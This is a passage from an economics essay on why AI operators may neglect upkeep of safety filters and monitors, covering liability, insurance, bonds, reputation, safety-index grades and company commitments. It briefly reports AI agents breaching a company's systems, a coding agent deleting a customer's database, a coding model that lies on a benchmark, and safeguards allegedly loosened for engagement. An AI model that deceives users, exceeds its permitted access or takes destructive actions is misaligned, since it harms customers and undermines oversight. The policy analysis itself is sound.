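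Suppose, for example, that *p*(*x*) = 0.04/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of dollars, and that every accident leads to a claim. If an accident causes $400m of harm, the best amount to spend is $3m, which cuts the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. An operator with $100m in assets spends only $1m, which leaves the chance at 2 percent. Compared with spending $3m, this saves the operator $2m but raises the expected harm to others by $4m. An operator with $25m or less in assets spends nothing.

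These results assume strict liability, under which an operator pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell (1986) found that negligence gives judgment-proof parties a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees them from liability. In the example, an operator with $150m would spend about $1.4m on care under strict liability and still expect to pay out about $2.4m, a total of $3.9m. Under negligence, it could spend $3m on care and owe nothing, so it would take full care.

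This result depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability instead produces more care. If an accident would take everything an operator has, money spent on care leaves it worse off only when no accident happens, which makes care slightly cheaper under strict liability. AI upkeep requires spending on wages and computing, so the second assumption fits it better. However, Shavell points out that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it is a weak reason to prefer either rule if serious incidents are rare.

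### Compulsory insurance, asset requirements and bonds

Few judgment-proof operators will buy full insurance voluntarily. An operator with $100m that buys $400m of cover spends three-quarters of its premium on losses its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, even a risk-averse party buys no cover if its assets fall below a certain level, which is why a government might make insurance compulsory.

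If the operator is insured for the full $400m, upkeep in the first example reduces the insurer's expected payouts by 0.01 × 0.25 × $400m, or $1m a month. The operator gains only if the insurer can see the upkeep and reflect it in the premium. If the premium falls by the full $1m, the operator spends $0.5m on upkeep and comes out $0.5m ahead. If the insurer passes on less than half of the saving, upkeep costs the operator more than it saves in premiums.

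Suppose instead that the insurer cannot tell a maintained filter from a neglected one and charges the same premium for both. The operator then gains nothing from upkeep, compared with $0.25m a month before the insurance. Compulsory cover has removed an already weak incentive, although it makes victims more likely to be compensated. Shavell found more generally that fully insured parties take no care if insurers cannot observe it.

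Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. Shavell contrasts installing a safety device, which an insurer may be able to verify easily, with training a nuclear plant's staff, which it may not. An insurer can confirm that an AI operator has a misuse filter, but will find it harder to learn whether anyone updated the filter last month or answers alarms at night. An inspection before the policy starts cannot show what the operator does later in the year, so the insurer needs regular test results, or terms that make cover depend on a schedule of tests. But if the insurer refuses a claim under such terms after a lapse, the victims are left with whatever the operator can pay.

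Paying an insurance premium can also weaken the incentive. In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, someone with assets of 50 could cause harm of 100. Spending 2.49 on care would reduce the chance of harm from 15 percent to 10 percent and save 2.5 in expected liability, so it is just worth doing. If they first had to pay a premium of 1, they would have only 49 left to lose, and the same care would save 2.45, which is less than it costs.

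A minimum asset requirement, which bars anyone with less than a set amount from the activity, doesn't have this effect. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe care, but that an asset requirement may be better when they cannot. But an asset requirement also excludes small firms whose services are worth more than the harm they are likely to do. A start-up that could easily afford $100,000 for its expected harm might be shut out because it doesn't have $400m in assets.

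Governments can also require a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the operator forfeits if it fails to meet an obligation. If the operator or its investors put up the money, they lose it when harm occurs, so they have a reason to pay for upkeep even if nobody outside can see it. Raising *A* from $100m to $250m would be enough in the first example. If a bonding company provides a guarantee instead, it usually has the right to recover any payout from the operator, but it cannot recover more than the operator has, so it too must judge how careful the operator is.

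Bonds and insurance do not raise *t* on their own. In the first example, even full cover with perfect pricing gives the operator only a quarter of the $4m that society gains.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

In June 2001, Texas passed a law that tightened its bonding rules for oil and gas producers. Until then, some small producers could abandon their wells and leave the state to plug them (seal them to prevent leaks). Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure what changed.

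Each firm became subject to the requirement when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare output in any month of that year between firms that already had to post a bond and firms that did not yet have to. He compared environmental damage and firms' exits from the industry before and after the rule.

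Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* checks these estimates against Louisiana, where the rule did not apply. The main effects were:

- **Exit:** the share of firms leaving the industry rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect, from around 10 or 11 percent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, it rose from 16.5 percent the year before to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it hardly moved.
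- **Output:** production by the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Licence renewals in neighbouring years had no measurable effect.
- **Orphan wells:** wells that departing firms left for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about 3.
- **Rule violations:** breaches of water-protection rules fell by just under a quarter.
- **Blowouts:** uncontrolled releases from wells fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or 51 percent when compared with Louisiana.

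The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found no noticeable change in large drillers' violations, as the theory predicts, since large firms already had enough to lose. Some of the improvement came from better practice, but many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. A similar rule for AI might achieve much of its effect by driving out careless operators, but it might also drive out some careful ones that could not afford the bond.

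The evidence on exit and output is strongest because the renewal dates were staggered. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the blowout estimate compares statewide monthly totals before and after June 2001. The comparison with Louisiana helps rule out a national trend, but Louisiana had fewer firms and less detailed records.

Bonds suit wells better than they suit AI systems. A well stays in one place, its operator is on record, and the cost of plugging it is fairly predictable. With AI, someone whose computer is infected may never learn which chatbot, if any, helped write the malware. Blowouts are the closest comparison to AI incidents because they are accidents that careful work makes less likely, but a blowout still has an obvious location.

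Bond amounts also need to be kept up to date. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* reported that Texas had last revised its amounts in 1991 and that an operator with up to ten wells could post a single $25,000 bond. According to Oil & Gas Watch, operators that bond wells individually pay $2 per foot of depth, whereas plugging cost about $16 per foot in 2024. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

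Firms that would have to pay for larger bonds resist the increases. In 2003, supporters of a bill to roll back parts of the Texas law argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. The bond market may have been failing, or bonding companies may have been charging prices that reflected those producers' risks.

Firms can also sell a liability to someone less able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states, about 8 percent of which changed operators in a typical year. NBER's summary of the work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The difference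 was larger for wells that went to small firms.

Some of these sales make sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. But the pattern is a concern for AI rules, because a developer could move a risky service to a subsidiary with few assets, or license it to a reseller, and a bond that applied only to the developer would no longer cover it.

### What AI insurance covered in 2025 and 2026

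For years, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might or might not pay for losses involving it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy could cover liability for faulty software. Fenwick says insurers are now removing this ambiguity by explicitly covering AI or, more commonly, excluding it.

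The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording. Its form CG 40 47, introduced in January 2026, applies to commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for injury to other people and damage to their property. The form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association for American insurance agents, gives the form's definition of generative AI, which covers machine-based systems that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. A general-purpose chatbot clearly meets this definition.

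Insurers can choose whether to use the form. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that, by July 2026, more of them were filing with state regulators for permission to use ISO's three AI endorsements (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

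Operators may still be covered by other policies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption after an AI failure, and that directors' and officers' policies may cover claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities. Neither kind of cover would do much to compensate a stranger harmed by the system. A cyber policy might pay if the housing office's assistant leaked residents' files, but an operator with the new exclusion could not rely on its general liability policy if a chatbot's answer led to a physical injury.

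The exclusion applies because of the technology involved, whatever the condition of its safety layers, so an operator that retests its filter every month loses the same cover as one that never does. The exclusion does not reward upkeep, but it does make the operator bear the loss itself. In the first example, an uninsured operator gains $0.25m a month from upkeep, compared with nothing if its insurer cannot observe upkeep and up to $1m if the insurer can. Having no insurance therefore encourages upkeep more than having an insurer that cannot observe it. Victims fare worse without insurance, however, since they can recover no more than $100m of their $400m loss.

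An insurer that wanted to reward upkeep would need dated results from fresh test attacks, response times to planted alerts and a list of overdue repairs. The operator should not be the only one choosing the tests, because it could pick easy ones to get the reward, just as a team could to earn a bonus. Insurers set Texas drillers' premiums partly on their history of safe operation, but a record of spills and violations is much easier to check than the state of an AI system's safety filter.

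### The case for strict liability

The difficulty of observing upkeep is a strong argument for strict liability, which makes operators pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how often the operator should have retested its filter and whether it did so. Strict liability leaves the decision about how often to retest to the operator, which knows its own system best. It also makes the operator consider whether to offer a service at all. Shavell notes that parties who take due care under a negligence rule do not pay for the harm they cause, so they may engage in a dangerous activity too often.

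Strict liability can also raise *t*, because victims no longer have to prove that the operator was at fault. Suppose they can trace half of all incidents to an operator but can prove a lapse in only half of those cases. If good upkeep prevents nearly all serious incidents, it saves the operator about $0.25m a month in payouts under negligence and $0.5m under strict liability. Strict liability therefore doubles the incentive, but the saving still only equals the cost of upkeep in the first example. A modest increase in *A* would then make upkeep pay.

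It is harder to make upkeep pay when neglect could cause a catastrophe, because the harm can exceed what the operator owns. If neglect adds a 0.05% monthly chance of $10bn in harm, the expected loss to society is $5m a month. An operator with $100m and a 25% chance of being traced would expect to pay $12,500 a month. Even under a stricter rule, the operator couldn't pay more than it has. Insurance may not cover the rest, because many operators rent the same few models, and a single flaw could produce claims on all their policies at once. An insurer might refuse such a risk or run out of money.

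One response is for courts to charge operators more than the harm done in small incidents when the same kind of neglect could also cause a disaster. If a poorly maintained monitor leads to ten small breaches for every disaster, courts could use those breaches to make the operator pay for the risk of the disaster while it is still solvent. This requires courts to estimate how close a small incident came to being a large one, and judges' estimates could differ widely.

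Shavell's other remedies can work even when an operator can't pay for the harm it causes. Regulators can require precautions before anyone is harmed, if they know which ones are needed. Courts can extend liability to a richer party that controls the operator's conduct, such as a developer that could cut off a careless start-up. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but they are expensive for society to impose. Because each remedy is imperfect, Shavell suggests that a combination would work best. For harms larger than any operator or insurer could pay, liability can be only one part of that combination.

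Causation is hard to prove even for ordinary incidents. Under strict liability, victims need not prove that the operator was careless, but they must still prove that its system caused the harm. Someone who writes malware may have used several chatbots or none, and most of the evidence is in the operators' logs.

Neglect can make this evidence worse, because a monitor that has stopped working also stops recording, which makes incidents harder to trace to the operator. Suppose that with good upkeep the monthly chance of an incident is 1 percent and victims can trace 40 percent of incidents, while under neglect the chance is 2 percent and they can trace 15 percent. If the operator pays $100m for each traced incident, it expects to pay $0.4m a month if it maintains the monitor and $0.3m if it doesn't, so neglect would be cheaper even if upkeep were free.

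Courts could counter this by presuming that an operator caused the harm when its logs are missing and its system could plausibly have been involved. If a neglectful operator then had a 60 percent chance of being traced, its expected payouts would rise to $1.2m a month, and upkeep costing $0.5m would save it $0.8m. The presumption would sometimes make an operator pay for harm it did not cause, but an operator with good logs could use them to show that it was not involved.

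## Where customers and investors enforce upkeep

An operator that neglects its safety layers can lose lawsuits and customers, and it may lose the customers first. But customers punish neglect only if it harms them, they notice the harm, they can trace it to the operator, and they can leave.

| Lapse | Does it harm the customer? | Does the customer notice? | Can the customer attribute it? | Can the customer leave? |
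|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a business customer's database | Yes | Yes, quickly | Usually, from its own logs | Yes, at some cost |
| The housing office's assistant shows one resident's file to another | Yes, the first resident | Often not | Rarely | No, the city has one housing office |
| Self-harm safeguards weaken in long conversations | Yes, some users | Perhaps only the family, later | With the transcript | Yes |
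| A malware filter misses new attacks | No, it harms strangers | No | No | Yes, but has little reason to |

Only the first lapse meets all four conditions. Investors have a similar problem. They care about future revenue and legal claims, but they cannot account for a decayed filter they don't know about.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), where repairs are a leading example. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. A safety layer is similar, because a customer who has had no trouble with a chatbot has learned almost nothing about its filters.

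*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how reputation can protect quality when courts cannot. Customers pay more than it costs to make a good product, which gives the seller extra profit. A seller that secretly cuts quality saves money for a while, but loses that extra profit once customers find out and stop buying. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the lost future profits are worth more than the saving.

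A simplified version of the argument works for upkeep. Let *c* be the monthly cost of upkeep, π the monthly profit from customers who would leave if they learned of neglect, *q* the chance each month that they learn of it, and *r* the monthly interest rate. An operator that maintains its layers earns π every month, which is worth π/*r* today. An operator that neglects them earns π + *c* until customers find out, which is worth (π + *c*)/(*r* + *q*). Upkeep therefore pays when

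π × *q* ≥ *r* × *c*

If upkeep costs $0.5m a month and the interest rate is 1 percent a month, a 10 percent monthly chance that customers discover neglected upkeep makes it worthwhile for an operator with $50,000 of monthly profit at stake. The profit needed rises to $0.5m a month at a 1 percent chance and $5m at 0.1 percent, and no amount is enough if customers never find out.

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers discover a product's quality after buying it and that a seller who cheats then loses their business. For a credence good, *q* may be close to zero. A separate problem arises when the harm falls on third parties. Customers who learn that a malware filter has decayed may stay, because the decay doesn't hurt them and may even mean fewer refusals. In that case π is close to zero, and making the decay public does little to change the operator's incentive. Some customers would leave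 on principle or to avoid a scandal, but harm to third parties does not reliably drive customers away.

### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider rents its AI model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. When such accidents happen, the agencies lose reputation or pay fines, while the provider bears none of these losses directly.

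The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses, counting the model's baseline safety as 1, and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's task. A larger *b* makes accidents more expensive to the firm, and β determines how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The cost that no amount of safety data can remove is *a*.

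The provider recovers its safety spending through the access fee. A safer model saves each firm money on accidents and on its own training, so the firm will pay more for it. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $6m and is worth $1m to each of ten firms, and the provider can bargain for 40 percent of that value. The provider would collect only $4m, so it will reject the improvement even though the firms would gain $10m. By the time the firms bargain with the provider, it has already spent the money, and no firm has a reason to compensate it for the benefit to the other nine. The provider recovers even less if it charges by the token, because that raises the firms' running costs and they use the model less.

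Competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. With four firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 41 percent more safety data than it would under coordination.

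Adding competitors can still reduce safety investment, because it also reduces each firm's profit. In the same example, the amount of safety data each firm wants falls by about a third when the number of firms rises from two to ten. The provider's incentive grows, however, because it can charge more customers for the same improvement. Total investment may therefore fall as the first competitors enter, then rise as more follow.

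Tsoy also works out what a regulator could do:

| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for firms' finished systems | Raises it if the standard is stricter than what firms already do | Firms may stop using the model |
| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | Never lowers the total | The provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits may slow adoption |
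| Subsidies for safety work | Raises it if they go to whoever would do the extra work | Public expense |

An audit of the provider can have less effect than it appears to. If the provider makes its model safer while firms are still adding their own safety data, the firms add less and total safety stays the same. Total safety rises only once the provider alone supplies more than the firms wanted in total. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on to them.

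### When buyers cannot see safety

In the economic model, the firms know how safe the provider's AI model is when they bargain over the fee. If they didn't, the fee couldn't depend on the provider's actual safety work, so every dollar spent on that work would lower the provider's profit by a dollar. In a one-off deal, the provider would then do no safety training beyond the baseline.

Firms that expected this could do more training themselves, but the housing office has no machine-learning staff and would have to rely on the provider's concern for its reputation. That works only if customers have a reasonable chance of discovering neglect.

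Tsoy's provider also makes its investment once, and the benefit doesn't decay. Upkeep requires continued spending after the customer has signed. If the housing office has agreed a fee for the year, updating the filter in March can earn the provider more only when the contract comes up for renewal, and only if the office can tell that the update happened.

Tsoy's main model leaves out direct harm to consumers, except where it leads to fines or lost reputation for firms. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that the best level of safety spending could rise or fall. Safer models cause less harm per use, but they also make the service cheaper to run, so people use it more. Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. In another theoretical study, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari find that weak safety regulation can backfire, which does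 not happen in Tsoy's model. No data from real AI markets has established either outcome, so relying on competition to keep filters working would be a mistake.

### Evidence from airlines and nuclear plants

Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine's maintenance record. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether airlines under financial pressure have worse safety records, using data on 35 large scheduled US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared their accident rates with earlier operating margins, so that losses from an accident were less likely to be mistaken for its cause. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, and the relationship was stronger among smaller carriers.

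This is a correlation, and poor management could cause both low profits and accidents. Still, it contradicts the simple view that profit comes at the expense of safety. An airline with money to spare may find it easier to keep up maintenance, and has more future profit to lose in a crash. For AI, the result suggests watching operators that are short of cash. However, an airline has much stronger reasons to avoid a crash than an AI operator has to avoid helping someone write malware, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and everyone knows whose plane it was.

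In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) examined how a change in the profit motive affected safety at nuclear reactors. When American states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared several safety measures before and after the sales, using reactors that had not changed hands to account for industry-wide trends. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors generated more electricity.

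One explanation is that the same maintenance prevents both accidents and unplanned shutdowns. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is offline, so an owner paid by the megawatt-hour has a strong reason to maintain it. An AI service doesn't go offline when its misuse filter decays. The nuclear result therefore applies better to layers whose failure interrupts the service, such as defences against fraudulent accounts that overload the servers.

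Federal regulators inspected both industries throughout, so neither study shows what customers and investors would have achieved alone. Hausman's measures are also better evidence about routine safety than about the risk of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate that risk from a few years of data.

### Public grades for AI companies

If customers can't judge safety for themselves, someone else could grade it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, says it wants to create reputational pressure to offset the rewards for putting profit first.

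| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The indicators include safety benchmarks, rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, protection for whistleblowers and the handling of major incidents, but not regular tests of each company's deployed filters. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face the following month. The breach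 shows that a buyer can infer little from the grade about the current state of a company's monitoring, though it doesn't prove the grade wrong.

The choice of graders matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't maintain a filter on someone else's server, but it gives a buyer no evidence that the business user maintains one.

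*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, so most could do much better by copying what others already do. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

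These ratings cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. An operator could score well for promising to monitor its system while its monitor deteriorates. A low score is more informative, because vague promises make it hard to show that a company has broken them.

There is some evidence that companies pay attention to grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was affecting internal discussions. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, after little interest in earlier years. But Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey takes much less effort than staffing a night shift. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Grades may therefore influence companies more through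 prospective employees and officials than through customers.

### Commitments that companies weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the measures needed to keep risk acceptable. If a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, Anthropic was supposed to pause. The company removed that pledge in February 2026.

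Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay if it has a significant lead over all competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company also commits to delay if all relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their safety measures. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, but it has no duty to do so.

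Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

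The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The collective-action argument is reasonable up to a point, but it also shows the problem with leaving safety to the market. A company that expects to lose customers by pausing has a reason to drop its promise to pause before keeping it becomes expensive. A personal post from inside Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Customers who treated the pledge as binding were therefore relying on a guarantee that the text did not give.

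Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports another difficulty, raised by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Upkeep commitments could create similar pressure. If an operator promises to suspend its service whenever a filter's catch rate drops below 90 percent, the staff who run the test have a strong reason to report that the rate is still above 90.

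In the revised policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to report on them every three to six months. The policy offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. For someone assessing deployed safety layers, this promise is more useful than the old pledge to pause, because an outsider with access could test whether the filters meet it.

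Other companies have released models that arguably broke their own rules. Gallagher, drawing on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, by Gallagher's reading, its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

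### Whether customers or investors reacted

No study appears to have measured whether customers left Anthropic over the pledge. Writing after the change, Gallagher put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20bn. By the end of July it had passed $65bn, according to a Reuters source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). This growth rules out a mass departure but doesn't show that customers approved of the change. Many may never have heard of the pledge, and others may have disliked the change but wanted the product more.

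The graders' reaction was also limited. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but the company kept its C+ grade and first-place ranking. A buyer who looked only at the overall grade would not have known of the change.

Investors' views are harder to establish. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February 2026, so there is no share price to examine. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing companies behind expensive training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Testing this prediction about their incentives would require evidence from funding negotiations.

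A customer that wants fewer limits can punish an operator for maintaining them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That dispute was over permitted uses of the model, not neglected safety layers.

### The allegation that OpenAI relaxed safeguards for engagement

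Operators may also have a commercial reason to weaken a safeguard if it ends conversations that users would otherwise continue. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide make this their central claim, alleging in an October 2025 amended complaint that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm to increase engagement. They say that in May 2024 the company told the model not to end conversations about self-harm, replacing an earlier rule to refuse. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from the list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations.

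OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Two months before the amended complaint, the company wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it did not measure success by time spent.

The May 2024 change came just before the launch of GPT-4o, the model the teenager used, so only the February change would be a case of relaxing a safeguard after launch. OpenAI publishes its instructions for the model's behaviour, so outsiders can compare the wording over time, but they can't establish the motive from the wording. A company might tell its model to keep talking because an abrupt refusal could leave a person in distress with nobody to turn to, or because longer conversations improve its usage figures. Internal test results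 and messages from the people who made the decision would help a court distinguish between these motives.

The case also shows how slowly the reputation mechanism can work. Other users could not see the conversations, and the family learned of them only after the death. To reassure customers, an operator could publish how often its safeguards fail in long conversations, before and after each change to the instructions.

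### What business buyers can demand

A member of the public accepts the operator's standard terms and can do little except stop using the service. A business or public body may be able to negotiate, and it can make upkeep visible by writing tests into the contract. For the housing office, useful terms would include:

- monthly results from fresh test attacks, with the number of attacks and the share that the filters caught
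- notice before any change to the model or its filters, with time to retest
- permission to run its own test attacks, despite OpenAI's ban on bypassing protective measures
- a deadline for repairs, with a lower fee while a filter remains below the agreed catch rate
- the right to leave without penalty, and to take its data and settings along, if the operator misses the deadline twice

These terms change the result when buyers could not otherwise tell how safe a system is. If a filter's catch rate affects the fee every month, the provider earns something from updating the filter in March. The right to leave is worth little unless the housing office also has someone who can read the results and a second supplier it could realistically move to.

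A small office may have no power to get such terms from a large developer. A state purchasing agency that negotiates for hundreds of offices would have more power, and a large bank may already be able to insist on such terms. Smaller customers would also benefit if the developer maintains the same filters for everyone, but not if it reserves its best monitoring for customers who negotiated for it.

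Private buyers will mostly ask for tests of the harms that could affect them. A city also has a reason to ask about the malware filter, because its residents, who can vote in city elections, are among the people the filter protects.

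## Where voters enforce upkeep

Residents can vote out a mayor whose housing office neglects its AI assistant, and they can punish state or national politicians whose regulators fail to check private operators. But each voter has only one vote to judge everything a government does. Many residents will notice if housing applications take longer, but few will learn how many planted attacks the assistant's filters caught last month. Politicians know this when they divide money and staff.

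### A model of what governments neglect

Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, explain how a government that wants to be re-elected can neglect something its voters value highly. Their main example is India, which has prevented famines since independence but has a poor record on chronic malnutrition. Malnutrition kills far more people, but a famine concentrates its deaths in one place and time, so voters notice it and blame the government.

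In the model, a government provides two public goods, and voters observe an outcome *z* for each:

*z*₁ = τ + *e*₁ + ε₁

*z*₂ = τ + *e*₂ + ε₂

The government's competence, τ, affects both goods. Voters cannot observe *e*₁ and *e*₂, the government's effort and spending on each good. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ represent luck and poor measurement, and have mean zero and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Good 1 is more visible, so σ₁² is smaller than σ₂².

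Nobody knows τ in advance, not even the government, but everyone knows that competence varies around an average of τ̄ with variance σ₀². Voters combine this knowledge with the two outcomes, giving each piece of evidence a weight equal to its precision, *h*, which is one divided by its variance. Their estimate of the government's competence is

[*h*₀τ̄ + *h*₁(*z*₁ − *ê*₁) + *h*₂(*z*₂ − *ê*₂)] / (*h*₀ + *h*₁ + *h*₂)

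where *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the precisions of the prior knowledge and the two outcomes, and *ê*₁ and *ê*₂ are the efforts that voters expect.

The government then faces an election with probability *D*, which represents how democratic the country is. Without an election, it stays in office. If there is one, it wins when voters' estimate of its competence exceeds τ̄, the competence they expect of a challenger, by at least *c*. The challenger's advantage in charisma, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*c*₀ and *c*₀. Staying in office is worth *R* to the government.

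Raising the voters' estimate by one unit improves the government's chance of winning an election by 1/(2*c*₀), so it is worth *RD*/(2*c*₀). One more unit of effort on good 1 raises the estimate by *h*₁/(*h*₀ + *h*₁ + *h*₂). The government adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it gains, so

marginal cost of *e*₁ = *RD*/(2*c*₀) × *h*₁/(*h*₀ + *h*₁ + *h*₂)

The condition for good 2 is the same, with *h*₂ in place of *h*₁ at the top of the fraction. Voters expect this effort and subtract it from the outcome, so it does not mislead them about the government's competence. The government has to make it anyway, because a worse outcome would lead voters to underestimate that competence.

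These conditions do not depend on how much voters value each good. If voters give good 1 a weight of λ and good 2 a weight of 1 − λ, a planner who cared only about their welfare would choose efforts whose marginal costs were in the ratio λ to 1 − λ, whereas the government's are in the ratio *h*₁ to *h*₂. λ drops out because voters are choosing who will govern next. The model has only two terms, and a government makes no effort in its last term, so voters' future welfare depends only on competence. They treat both outcomes as evidence of competence, and a noisy outcome is poor evidence however much they value the good.

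A poll showing that voters worry about AI safety is therefore a poor predictor of whether officials will maintain a monitor. The main model omits any concern politicians have for the outcomes themselves, and including it would make the result less extreme.

### The effects of electoral pressure and publication

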